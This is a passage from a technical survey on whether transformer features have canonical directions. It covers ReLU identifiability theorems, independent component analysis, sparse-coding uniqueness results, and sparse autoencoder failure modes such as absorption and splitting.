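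Requiring bounded slope excludes the polynomial counterexamples. A response such as t³ has its Fourier weight too close to the origin to reveal a line, but its slope grows without limit, and polynomials with bounded slope have degree at most one. Linear responses remain an exception. If v₁ + v₂ = v₁′ + v₂′, then v₁·x + v₂·x = v₁′·x + v₂′·x for every x, so no experiment on f can distinguish the two pairs. Liu sees the theorem as a reason for optimism because it means that superposition alone doesn't make features unidentifiable.

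A transformer's MLP layer has this form: each of its outputs is a weighted sum of nonlinear functions of r·h, with h normalized. Of course, someone who has the weights can look up the read directions without any algorithm. The theorem's use for interpretability is that it rules out rivals. No other set of well-separated directions with nonlinear, bounded-slope responses computes the same function. (Many current models use gated units, which multiply a nonlinear readout of one direction by a linear readout of another. These aren't ridge functions, so the theorem doesn't cover them as it stands.)

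For deeper ReLU networks the geometry is more complicated. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, start from the fact that first-layer neurons have flat boundaries. A later neuron's boundary bends where it crosses the boundary of an earlier one, because the earlier neuron switches on or off there. The amount of bending gives the weight between the two neurons. Under three conditions, the boundaries determine the architecture, weights and biases of every hidden layer, up to reordering neurons and rescaling them:

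- Neighbouring regions must have different linear functions, so that no boundary is invisible.
- The boundaries of any two connected neurons must intersect.
- The network must not belong to an exceptional set of measure zero.

In practice, their algorithm recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. They also show that networks with symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling are not vanishingly rare.

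Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, consider architectures whose layers never get wider from input to output and whose hidden layers have at least two neurons. For each one, they construct a network whose function determines its weights, up to reordering and rescaling, among all non-degenerate networks of the same architecture. Crossings between boundaries matter here too, because if a flat boundary crosses too few others, nobody can tell whether a first-layer or a second-layer neuron produced it.

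Their condition on widths excludes a typical transformer MLP, which expands d inputs to 4d neurons. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, remove this condition and show that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has an open set of parameters that can be identified from the function. Because the set is open, sufficiently small changes to the weights stay within it, so these networks are not isolated cases. But they also construct another open set in which no neuron is removable and the weights can still vary continuously without changing the function. Neither result determines which set a given trained model is in.

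*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists two simpler ways for identification to fail in ReLU networks. A neuron with zero outgoing weights can have any read direction. Duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies also leaves the function unchanged, although this preserves the read direction.

Activations also have to cross a threshold for it to fix the feature directions. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a network in which layers 1 and 2 are identifiable together, and so are layers 2 and 3, but all three together are not. The second layer's outputs are bounded, and the third layer's biases are so large that its ReLUs never switch off, so the third layer is linear on every input that can reach it.

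In a transformer, RMSNorm gives every activation the same length (√d, before the gains), so a neuron whose boundary lies farther than that from the origin never switches. A closer boundary may still lie in a region that activations from ordinary text don't reach. When the features in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues are dense and equally important, the model stores them along arbitrary directions, even though its architecture has thresholds throughout. The thresholds therefore needed sparse data to affect the directions.

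### Linear readouts pass privilege on

If we remove the ReLU from the pentagon and feed its five outputs into another matrix B, the result is BWᵀh. Rotating the read directions by 36 degrees still changes the five outputs, but a suitable change to B cancels the effect, because only the product BWᵀ matters and it can be factorised in infinitely many ways. With the ReLU in place, where the rotation produced two outputs of 0.50, no change to B could restore the original function for all h.

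A linear map can still carry the privilege created by a threshold from one space to another. Suppose an attention head copies information from an earlier token to a later one by applying a matrix M to the earlier token's stream vector h. If a neuron at the later token reads along r, it responds to r·Mh = (Mᵀr)·h, so its threshold privileges the direction Mᵀr in the earlier token's stream.

Attention scores are closer to the quadratic case. A score is a sum of products of linear readouts from two tokens. Queries and keys can be transformed in opposite ways without changing the score, so it privileges no particular readouts. The softmax that follows is nonlinear, but it acts on the total score and so doesn't separate the individual products.

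The unembedding is a borderline case. Its row for the token "cat" is a special direction in the residual stream, since moving h along it raises the score of "cat", which is a linear readout of h. But the row is special because someone decided in advance that this output stands for "cat". If the scores had no labels, any invertible mixture of them would contain the same information, and the rows of the mixture would be equally special. Softmax does treat the scores one by one, but only because the vocabulary has already defined what they are. Because the vocabulary is what privileges these directions, they can't be a model for features that have no word of their own.

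A linear probe's weights likewise pick out a direction for "plural" because a researcher labelled the training sentences as singular or plural. The direction may still be useful, and the network may even use it.

### Read directions and write directions

So far, the vector that reads a feature and the vector that represents it have been the same. Elhage and colleagues designed the toy model this way, decoding with the transpose of the encoding matrix, partly to avoid ambiguity about which direction corresponds to a feature. A transformer reads and writes with separate weights, so the direction is ambiguous again.

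Shi and colleagues use separate matrices for the directions along which features enter the hidden vector (the columns of W) and the directions along which a decoder reads them (the columns of V). The linear part of the readout is VᵀWf, where f is the list of feature values. Thresholds act on the hidden vector's inner products with the columns of V, so they reveal those columns but don't determine W.

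If there are exactly d read directions and they are independent, there is a natural partner. Exactly one set of write directions makes each readout respond to its own feature and to no other, and linear algebra calls it the dual basis. (It consists of the read directions themselves, up to length, only if they are perpendicular.) An overcomplete set has no such unique partner. One could ask for write vectors that at least rebuild every activation from its inner products:

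h = (r₁·h)w₁ + … + (rₙ·h)wₙ

For the pentagon, wᵢ = 0.4rᵢ reconstructs h perfectly. But the five read directions sum to zero, so adding the same vector u, whatever it is, to every wᵢ changes the reconstruction by (r₁·h + … + r₅·h)u = 0. There are other solutions too. If u is large, the reconstruction is still perfect even though all five write directions point nearly the same way, which is absurd as a description of five separate features.

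The possible write directions narrow if we require the thresholds to work properly, so that when feature 1 is on alone with value 1, output 1 fires and the others stay at zero. A write vector of length 1 then has to lie almost exactly along r₁, because the threshold of 0.31 is only just high enough to keep the neighbouring outputs at zero. A write vector of length 0.5 can lean up to 20 degrees either way, so the thresholds confine it to a wedge but don't select a direction inside it. In a real residual stream, with thousands of dimensions, a write vector can lean in many more directions.

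An MLP neuron has a definite write vector in its weights, and its direction can be recovered from the kinks. When h crosses the neuron's boundary, the layer's matrix of derivatives jumps by the outer product of the neuron's write and read directions. But the neuron adds its write vector to the stream after reading the feature. Earlier layers put the feature there, and the vector they used need not resemble the neuron's write vector.

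Sometimes one direction serves both purposes. Levine cites the finding by Arditi and colleagues that, in several publicly released chat models, one direction in the residual stream predicts whether the model will refuse a request and also turns refusal on or off when researchers add or subtract it. This is an empirical finding about refusal and doesn't follow from the existence of thresholds. The threshold argument generally supports claims about probes much better than claims about steering vectors or the decoder columns of a sparse autoencoder, both of which are write directions. Finding the directions along which features enter the stream requires looking at the activations themselves.

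### Thresholds belong to neurons

In my view, the more serious gap is that each ReLU threshold in a real transformer's MLP layer belongs to a neuron, whereas in the pentagon each feature has its own ReLU by construction. The theorems identify the neurons' read directions, but they don't establish whether these are also feature directions.

The directions perpendicular to a layer's kinks can easily differ from the feature directions. Suppose a feature lies along the first axis of a plane, and a layer reads it with two neurons, ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 0.5) and ReLU(h₁ − h₂ − 0.5), whose outputs a later layer adds together. When the feature is on, with h = (1, 0), both neurons output 0.5 and the sum is 1. The kinks are perpendicular to (1, 1) and (1, −1), and neither is perpendicular to the feature's direction, so we could not find that direction by listing the kinks.

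Theory gives some reason to expect this in networks that compute with more features than they have neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni et al., 2024) considers the task of computing the AND of every pair of m sparse yes-or-no features. A direct approach needs one neuron per pair, but the paper's construction needs only about m^(2/3) neurons, up to logarithmic factors. The basic idea is that each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it stays at zero unless at least two features in its subset are on. To compute whether features 1 and 2 are both on, a later layer averages the neurons whose subsets include both. If only feature 1 and a third feature are on, the few of these neurons whose subsets also include the third feature are active, but most stay at zero, so the average is small.

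Every neuron in such a layer has a definite read direction, which is a sum of many feature directions. No neuron represents a single feature or a single AND. The thresholds are necessary because a linear layer can't compute AND, but the positions of their kinks don't reveal the individual features. Someone who knew the construction could try to split each read direction into a sum of feature directions. But with fewer neurons than features, there would be many ways to do this, and choosing one would require a further assumption, such as that each neuron reads only a small part of the dictionary.

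The correspondence is even weaker in deeper networks. *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Two Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2019) shows that with two hidden layers, the second derivative is no longer just a sum of matrices built from single weight vectors. Each second-layer neuron contributes through a mixture of first-layer directions, and the proportions of the mixture change with the input. The paper calls these mixtures entangled weights. In a transformer, a neuron ten layers later reads the stream at its own layer along a fixed direction. But it also responds indirectly to h at the current layer, through whatever the layers in between have done with it, and the direction of that indirect response changes from one input to the next.

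None of this makes the inference from claim 1 to claim 2 valid, because a network with thresholds does treat some directions differently from their rotated copies. Under the conditions above, thresholds in a plain MLP layer establish a canonical set of neuron read directions, about four for every dimension of the stream. One response is to take those neurons as the units of analysis. Defenders of a larger dictionary need to show that many neurons acting together create something like a threshold for each feature. The construction by Hänni and colleagues includes layers that clean up interference between features to keep a deep computation accurate. If language models do the same, they should react more strongly to a push along a feature direction than to an equal push along a mixture of feature directions. Researchers can test this prediction by perturbing the stream.

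## The case that sparse activations fix the feature directions

The activations can reveal feature directions that the thresholds do not determine. If h = Wf, where f lists the feature values on one input, the columns of W are the directions along which features enter the stream. Suppose we record h on millions of inputs but know neither W nor f. Statisticians and signal-processing engineers have long studied whether such a record determines W, which depends on how the feature values are distributed.

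### What a covariance matrix leaves open

The simplest summary of the recorded activations is their covariance matrix. If the feature values are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, this matrix is WWᵀ. As with exact reconstruction, replacing W with WQ for any rotation Q leaves this product unchanged, so the covariance determines the dictionary only up to rotation. Principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, usually gives a definite answer, but only because it requires the directions to be perpendicular in the stream, which feature directions need not be.

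If the feature values are Gaussian, recording more than the covariance doesn't help, because a Gaussian distribution has no further structure. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, gives the argument in a line. If f is a list of independent standard Gaussian values, then so is Qf, and

Wf = (WQᵀ)(Qf)

The right-hand side describes the same activations with a rotated dictionary whose feature values are also independent and Gaussian, so no amount of data can favour one description over the other.

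### Independent features that are not Gaussian

The distribution of independent feature values can reveal the feature directions, except when the values are Gaussian with equal variance. For example, suppose two perpendicular features have independent values that are usually near zero and occasionally large, each with density proportional to e^(−|f|). Points of equal joint density then satisfy |f₁| + |f₂| = constant, which is a square whose corners lie along the feature directions. Rotating the stream rotates the square too, so its corners still mark the features. For Gaussian values of equal variance, the curve is a circle, which has no corners.

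*Independent component analysis* (ICA) generalises this picture. Its classical form rests on the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, by which two weighted sums of the same independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that appears in both is Gaussian. If the true features are non-Gaussian, a rival dictionary whose coefficients were mixtures of their values would therefore violate the assumption that features are independent.

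Eriksson (2004), in *Contributions to Theory and Algorithms of Independent Component Analysis and Signal Separation*, states the conditions, which he proved with Visa Koivunen. The features must be independent, and no two feature directions may lie on the same line. The activations then determine the directions, up to order and scale, in either of two cases:

- No feature is Gaussian. There can be any number of features.
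- At most one feature is Gaussian, and the directions are linearly independent, so there are at most d of them.

Superposition falls under the first case. Eriksson notes that two sensors are enough, in theory, to identify the mixing directions of any number of non-Gaussian sources. Likewise, a two-dimensional stream could be enough to identify the directions of a hundred features.

However, it would not reveal the features' values on each input. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, point out that when there are more sources than observed variables, one may recover the mixing matrix but not the sources. In the pentagon, for example, a single activation can't show whether features 1 and 3 are both active or only feature 2 is, more weakly. But if the features are independent, a large sample could still reveal all five directions.

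A Gaussian feature in an overcomplete dictionary can have an ambiguous direction. Wang and Seigal give an example with three directions in a plane, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and a Gaussian feature along (1, 1). For suitable distributions of the other two features, replacing (1, 1) with (1, 2) gives the same distribution of activations. They prove that a single Gaussian feature can cause this ambiguity only if there is a new direction b for which bbᵀ is a weighted sum of the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ. (A similar condition limited the recovery of read directions from second derivatives.) For typical directions, no such b exists with at most d(d − 1)/2 features, which is 499,500 for a stream of width 1,000.

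The directions of the non-Gaussian features stay fixed up to order and scale, however many Gaussian features there are. A residual stream could therefore have a canonical set of sparse features plus a Gaussian remainder with no canonical directions.

The condition that no two feature directions lie on the same line excludes the pairs of opposite directions that often appear in toy models. ICA treats h = f₁ − f₂ as one feature that can be positive or negative. A model that allows only nonnegative feature values, as SAEs typically do, can represent f₁ and f₂ as separate features.

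### Kurtosis along a direction

One practical way to look for features is to search for directions along which the activations are far from Gaussian. Suppose the features are independent, have equal variance and lie along perpendicular directions. Let u be a unit vector with components u₁, u₂, … along those directions. Then, as Forré shows,

excess kurtosis along u = u₁⁴κ₁ + u₂⁴κ₂ + …

where κᵢ is the excess kurtosis of feature i (its kurtosis minus 3). The squares of the uᵢ add up to 1, so their fourth powers add up to less than 1 unless u is itself a feature direction. Mixing features therefore dilutes the excess.

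A feature that equals 1 on a fraction p of inputs and 0 on the rest has kurtosis 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3, which is about 98 at p = 1%. The kurtosis is about 50.5 along the direction halfway between two such features, and just under 4 along an equal mixture of 100 of them.

This use of kurtosis differs from the one that revealed the outlier coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah measured kurtosis across the stored coordinates of one activation at a time. Here we measure it along one fixed direction, across many inputs. To compare the two, suppose a stream of width 1,000 has 1,000 perpendicular features, each on for 1% of inputs, so that about ten are on at once.

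| Kurtosis | Features in random directions | Features along the coordinate axes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Across the coordinates of one activation | about 3 | about 98 |
| Across inputs, along a coordinate axis | about 3.3 | about 98 |
| Across inputs, along a feature direction | about 98 | about 98 |

Co-rotation takes us from one column to the other, which changes the first two rows completely and does not change the last. Activations whose coordinates look perfectly Gaussian can therefore have features that are very far from Gaussian, and claim 1 is compatible with the activations singling out 1,000 directions. Similarly, a training method that removes the outlier coordinates, such as OrthoAdam, need not remove the features.

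Kurtosis can miss features that ICA could in principle identify. A yes-or-no feature that is on for 21% of inputs has a kurtosis of 3, the same as a Gaussian, although its distribution is very different. Forré gives a similar example with three values, and notes that this is why the theorems require features to be non-Gaussian but place no condition on their kurtosis.

The features most likely to be in superposition may be easier to find. Shi and colleagues describe a toy model by Scherlis and colleagues (2022) in which it can be optimal for features to share dimensions if their kurtosis is above 3, while below 3 each feature gets either a whole dimension or none. If language models behave similarly, the overlapping features would have high kurtosis.

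### One or two active features in a plane

Another group of theorems assumes sparsity instead of the independence that ICA requires. The pentagon is a good example of how they work.

Suppose exactly one of the five features is on at a time, and its value varies. Every activation then lies on one of five rays, 72 degrees apart, and a plot of the data shows the feature directions. Rotating the stream by 20 degrees turns the rays by the same angle. Rotating only the dictionary by that angle puts every activation between two dictionary directions, so describing an activation takes two active entries instead of one.

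Now suppose exactly two features are on at a time, in every combination and with varying values. The activations then fill the plane instead of lying on separate rays. Any point in the plane is a nonnegative combination of two neighbouring directions of the pentagon, and also of two neighbouring directions of the pentagon turned by 20 degrees. Both dictionaries describe every activation with at most two active entries, so a limit of two doesn't distinguish between them.

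Occasional overlaps do much less harm. If each feature is on independently for 5% of inputs, about 77% of activations are zero, 20% have one feature on, and 2% have two or more. The rays still contain 90% of the nonzero activations.

### When only one sparse dictionary fits

The general theorem replaces the rays with subspaces. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, assume that each activation uses at most k of m features, and that any 2k feature directions are linearly independent. The second assumption, called the *spark condition*, ensures that two different lists of feature values, each with at most k nonzero entries, never produce the same activation. They prove that, given enough samples of every combination of k features, any m directions that can rebuild every activation using at most k of them at a time are the original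 feature directions, up to order and scale.

The proof works roughly as follows:

1. Activations that use the same k features lie in the k-dimensional subspace spanned by those features' directions.
2. A rival dictionary has only finitely many combinations of k entries. With enough samples in one subspace, it must use the same combination for at least k of them, so those k entries span the same subspace.
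3. The direction of a feature is the line where all the subspaces that contain it meet. With k = 2, for example, the plane of features 1 and 2 meets the plane of features 1 and 3 along the direction of feature 1.

An earlier theorem by Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) also required the rival dictionary to satisfy the spark condition and its coefficients to vary enough. Hillar and Sommer's theorem doesn't need these assumptions, so it also rules out rivals that violate them.

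Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, show that almost every overcomplete dictionary satisfies the spark condition if the space has at least 2k dimensions, where k is the number of features active at once. This explains why the pentagon, which lies in a plane, allows only one active feature at a time. Two would need four dimensions. Similarly, a stream of width 1,000 allows up to 500 active features at a time.

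They also show that the data need not contain every combination of features. It can be enough that, for each feature, the combinations containing it have no other feature in common. For example, if 100 features are arranged in a 10 × 10 grid and the ten active features always form a whole row or column, there are only 20 combinations. Each feature is still the only one shared by its row and its column, so its direction can be found.

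If the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered directions is at most proportional to it. If a researcher overestimates the number of features, a dictionary that fits the data must still contain some of the true directions. In the grid example, any such dictionary of 110 directions must contain at least 90 of the 100 true ones, or approximations of them if there is noise.

The guarantees require impractically large amounts of data. For the grid, the proof uses more than 100 trillion activations from each of the 20 combinations. Far fewer would probably be enough, but the theorem can't directly certify an SAE trained on a realistic sample. Checking the spark condition is also computationally hard in general.

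There is some evidence that the conclusion holds with ordinary amounts of data. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment on 16 × 16 patches of natural photographs, for which sparse coding is known to produce a dictionary of small striped patterns. Researchers used a random matrix to compress the patches to half as many numbers, a much more drastic change of coordinates than a rotation, and then learned a dictionary from the compressed data. This dictionary looked like noise, but the striped patterns reappeared when the researchers correlated the learned coefficients with the original patches, so the sparse code had survived the compression.

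ICA and the sparse-coding theorems don't rely on lengths or angles in the stream. Multiplying every activation h by an invertible matrix S changes the dictionary from W to SW, but independence, sparsity and the spark condition still hold. Activations can therefore determine write directions even in a network without normalization, where the angles between those directions have no fixed meaning.

### From a unique dictionary to a trained autoencoder

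A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may not find the right dictionary, even if that dictionary is unique. Even if training reaches the minimum of the SAE's objective, that minimum may lie at a different dictionary.

This can happen because many SAEs add a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' values (an L1 penalty). Suppose two features have perpendicular unit directions and both are on with value 1. The true dictionary reconstructs h = (1, 1) with a penalty of 2. A single latent for the combination, with unit direction (0.71, 0.71), reconstructs it with a penalty of 1.41. An SAE with a spare latent can therefore lower its penalty by adding the combination, without making reconstruction worse.

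The extra latent still lowers the L1 penalty if the two values differ. For h = (1, 0.5), the penalty is 1.5 with the true dictionary and 1.21 with the combination plus feature 1. Both descriptions use two latents, so an extra direction can lower the L1 penalty even when it doesn't reduce the number of active latents. How much it lowers the average penalty depends on how often the features coincide. Two independent features that are each on for 1% of inputs coincide on one input in 10,000, but related features may coincide far more often.

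Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, present what they believe is the first SAE training algorithm with a proof that it recovers the true features. Their model assumes that each activation is a sum of a few features with nonnegative coefficients, drawn from a dictionary that can be overcomplete. The algorithm adjusts each latent's bias during training to keep it sparse without letting it become permanently inactive, rather than relying on a penalty. They prove that the algorithm recovers every feature if the activations come from their model and satisfy some further conditions.

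Chen and colleagues also tested a practical variant on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. It matched the best available trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and its features were more consistent between training runs than those of TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active. These results are encouraging, but they can't confirm that the variant recovered the models' true features, because nobody knows what those features are.

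Other theoretical results are less encouraging. Shi and colleagues report that Cui and colleagues (2025) derived the optimal solutions of SAEs in certain settings and found that these match the true features only if the features are extremely sparse. They also report that Tang and colleagues (2026) found that the objectives of SAEs and related methods can fail to identify the features. These objectives can themselves encourage dead latents, which never fire, and absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs. These results don't contradict the recovery proof, since each depends on its own assumptions about the data and the training objective. But they do mean that a low training loss is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions.

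Even an SAE with the right directions may misread which features are active. If the dictionary is known, finding the active features is a problem in *compressed sensing*, which recovers sparse signals from few measurements. Levine cites a theorem that, for random directions, an optimisation procedure exactly recovers the values of k active features out of m once the width reaches a constant times k log(m/k). By contrast, Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a width that grows almost as fast as k² to read every combination of active features accurately. An SAE's encoder adds only a simple nonlinearity to such a map and doesn't solve an optimisation problem for each activation, so it may fail on activations that a slower method could decode.

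### Where language models break the assumptions

The least realistic assumption is that the features are independent. Chen and colleagues illustrate their model with a sentence in which the features "muddy footprint" and "broken window" together help to predict the word "burglary". The example shows two features adding up in one activation, but they are unlikely to be independent, because stories that mention one of these clues are presumably more likely than other texts to mention the other.

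ICA's theorems don't allow such dependence. The sparse-coding theorems allow a good deal of it, as the grid of rows and columns shows, but they require that any two features sometimes appear separately. If two features always appear together, every subspace that contains one also contains the other. The activations can then determine at most the plane the two directions span, and if the ratio of the features' values never changes, only a single line in that plane. A milder version arises when one feature implies another, as "dog" implies "animal", because the more specific feature never appears without the general one.

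When two features usually but not always appear together, it is harder to judge whether sparsity fixes their directions. The few inputs where only one appears are enough in principle to fix both directions, but an SAE might ignore those inputs with little increase in its loss, and noise could hide them.

Exact sparsity is also doubtful. The theorems assume that every activation is a combination of at most k features plus a small error, but SAEs usually leave part of a real activation unexplained. If that remainder is independent Gaussian noise, ICA can still identify the other directions. But the theorems don't guarantee what a sparse dictionary will recover if the remainder consists of many weak features or structure that isn't a sum of fixed directions.

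The argument from sparsity refutes claim 2 for networks whose activations satisfy these conditions, and shows that the freedom to rotate the stream is no obstacle. It doesn't establish that language models satisfy them. In September 2026, Levine listed the most relevant theoretical question as open: if features co-occur, when does minimising reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty recover their true directions rather than merge the features that appear together?

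## The case that no feature dictionary is canonical

Sceptics can argue for claim 2 without appealing to rotation. They keep the network and its activations fixed and look for different dictionaries that describe the activations equally well, or for a wrong dictionary that scores better than the right one. Defenders of canonical features usually reply that such evidence shows a flaw in how sparse autoencoders are trained and doesn't rule out a canonical dictionary. This reply is more convincing against some of the results than others.

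### Absorption

Suppose w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, and feature 2 is never on without feature 1. Feature 1 could be "starts with S" and feature 2 "is the word *short*". If each feature has value 1 when it is on, h is always 0, w₁ or w₁ + w₂. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe a family of two-latent SAEs for this data, with no biases and a parameter δ between 0 and 1:

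encoder rows: w₁ − δw₂ and w₂

decoder columns: w₁ and w₂ + δw₁

At δ = 0 the decoder columns are the true feature directions, but the reconstruction is exact for every δ:

- If h = w₁, the latents are 1 and 0, and the decoder returns w₁.
- If h = w₁ + w₂, the latents are 1 − δ and 1, and the decoder returns (1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂.
- If h = 0, both latents are 0, and so is the output.

Let p₁₀ be the probability that feature 1 is on alone, and p₁₁ the probability that both are on. The average L1 penalty is p₁₀ + (2 − δ)p₁₁, which falls as δ rises. At δ = 1, the first latent does not activate on "short", and the second latent supplies both directions. Chanin and colleagues call this *absorption*, because the specific latent has absorbed the general feature.

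There is a possible catch. The second decoder column gets longer as δ rises, and an SAE can always lower an L1 penalty by lengthening its decoder columns, which is why many SAEs keep them at length 1. But the penalty still falls under that constraint:

| δ | Latents when both features are on | Penalty | Penalty with columns of length 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 1.5 | 1.62 |
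| 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1.41 |

The uniqueness theorems for sparse data don't guarantee recovery of w₂, because feature 2 never appears alone. All the nonzero activations lie along w₁ or w₁ + w₂, so the absorbed dictionary is the sparsest, with at most one active latent per input.

Later layers could still favour the original directions. If one neuron reads along w₁ and another along w₂, the original dictionary connects each neuron to one latent, while the absorbed dictionary connects the first neuron to both. But if the neurons read along w₁ − w₂ and w₂, so that they respond to "S-word other than *short*" and "*short*", the absorbed dictionary connects each neuron to one latent. Both networks have the same activations, so reconstruction and sparsity can't distinguish them.

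The algebra only compares members of one family, so Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on toy data with four perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the SAE found all four. When one feature (the specific one) could appear only alongside another (the general one), the SAE showed absorption for that pair but still found the other two. Weaker absorption also appeared when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. The general feature's latent was then 1 when that feature was on alone, but only 0.67 when both were on.

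These toy results fit the defenders' reply well. The researchers had put four features into the data, and the SAE misreported two of them.

The best example from a language model also gives the defenders some support. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a latent that seems to mean "starts with S" does not fire on the word "short", but a latent for "short" does. The "short" latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly. Removing it from the activation sharply reduced the model's preference for "S" when the model was asked for the word's first letter. Removing only the part of the latent outside the probe's direction had no significant effect. So the model seems to use much the same "starts with S" direction for "short" as for other words, although the SAE captures it in a different latent.

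That example is one word in one SAE, but Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. However, as Shi and colleagues point out, Chanin's group measured absorption against probes trained on spelling labels, not against units known to belong to the model. The rates can therefore show that SAE latents detect first letters unreliably, but not whether the model has a canonical feature for each letter.

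### Splitting

A wider SAE often replaces one latent with several narrower ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for punctuation marks that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. This may leave no latent for punctuation in general, even if that is the category the model uses.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) shows that splitting, which could reveal finer structure in the network, can also happen where there is none. Its example uses 100-dimensional data in two Gaussian clusters, centred on μ and −μ, where μ has length 2. Each cluster has variance 1 in every direction. The natural dictionary has two latents, one pointing at each cluster.

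They compared the best two-latent SAE of that form with one built from 1,000 directions drawn at random from the same distribution. The random SAE had a lower total loss at every penalty strength they tried, up to the point where the two-latent SAE fired on fewer than 2% of inputs. More data wouldn't change this, because the construction doesn't depend on a training sample. The SAEs they trained on the data also used many latents.

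The size of the noise explains much of why the SAE objective gives a better score to 1,000 latents than to two along μ. The average squared length of an activation is 104, of which only 5 lies along μ. The two latents therefore leave at least 95% of the squared length unexplained, while 1,000 latents can fit some of the noise. Isotropic Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so the extra latents can't be features of the data. The data is furthest from Gaussian along the line through the two centres, so ICA could identify that direction.

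Makelov and colleagues studied GPT-2 on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". One relevant property is whether the name to be predicted came first or second. Their SAEs split this property into ten or more latents, each active on a small set of sentences with no obvious theme. The property may not belong to the best sparse description of the model's activations, so the researchers don't conclude that the SAEs failed.

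The same task provides an unusually clear case of two good dictionaries for one set of activations, and neither comes from an SAE. Using labelled sentences, Makelov and colleagues approximated each activation as a sum of three vectors:

h ≈ (name to predict) + (repeated name) + (order)

They also tried a dictionary with a separate vector for each name in each order, so that each activation is a sum of two vectors. The second dictionary can reproduce the first exactly by adding half of the order vector to each name vector:

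h ≈ (name to predict + ½ order) + (repeated name + ½ order)

The two dictionaries gave nearly the same reconstructions. The second is sparser but needs almost twice as many entries. With either one, a researcher can change a name by swapping one vector. Changing the order takes one swap with the first dictionary and two with the second.

A complaint about bad objectives is weak here, because the researchers chose both dictionaries by hand and both work. But a third dictionary, with vectors for the first, second and third name in the sentence, approximated the model's behaviour poorly, so not every dictionary works.

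There is also some evidence that the first dictionary describes the network's computation better, even if both describe its activations equally well. Makelov and colleagues broke down the attention scores of one head into products of query and key vectors from that dictionary. Nearly all the products were close to zero, except those that paired a property with itself, such as order with order. In the second dictionary, every name vector contains half of the order vector, so products between different names would also contain a share of the order signal, and the pattern would be less clean.

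### Are SAE latents complete and atomic?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) define "canonical" more strictly than this report does. They require canonical units to be unique, complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and devised one test for completeness and another for atomicity.

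*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tests completeness by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, which it calls *stitching*. If a latent's direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller SAE, adding it usually improved the reconstruction. Adding more similar latents usually made it worse, because the smaller SAE then represented the same information twice. Adding all the dissimilar latents from the SAE with 1,536 latents to the one with 768 reduced the reconstruction error by almost 10%. One of the added latents responds to the phrase "make sure", for which the smaller SAE has no close counterpart.

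Defenders of a canonical dictionary can accept this result, because a dictionary that is too small will miss features even if the features are well defined. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so the smallest SAE wasn't overcomplete. But the larger SAEs also seem incomplete, because the error was still falling at the last doubling in size, from 1.21 to 1.14. The experiment therefore provides no evidence of a size at which the list of features ends.

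Leask and colleagues tested whether SAE latents are atomic by training a *meta-SAE*, which is an SAE trained on the decoder columns of another SAE instead of on activations. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, or meta-latents, and was trained on the 49,152 decoder columns of a large SAE. It explained 55.47% of the columns' variance, with about four meta-latents active per column. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with "E", among others. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the correct latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

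The parts also resembled the latents of smaller SAEs trained directly on GPT-2's activations. This suggests that large SAEs combine the latents of small ones, which the sparsity penalty favours. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, but a blue square then activates two of them. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, and activate only one at a time.

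The defenders take the six features to be the network's own and the nine to be an artefact of the penalty. The experiment is compatible with that reading but can't confirm it. Shi and colleagues note that the meta-SAE reconstructs decoder weights and that the test involves no activations or interventions. The test therefore doesn't show whether GPT-2 itself processes "Einstein" as a combination. The unexplained 45% of the variance may be noise, or it may include something specific to Einstein that a later layer uses.

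Leask and colleagues are themselves unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend choosing an SAE's size to suit the task. When they used single latents to predict properties such as the sentiment of a review, the effect of size on accuracy varied by dataset.

### Animals and attributes

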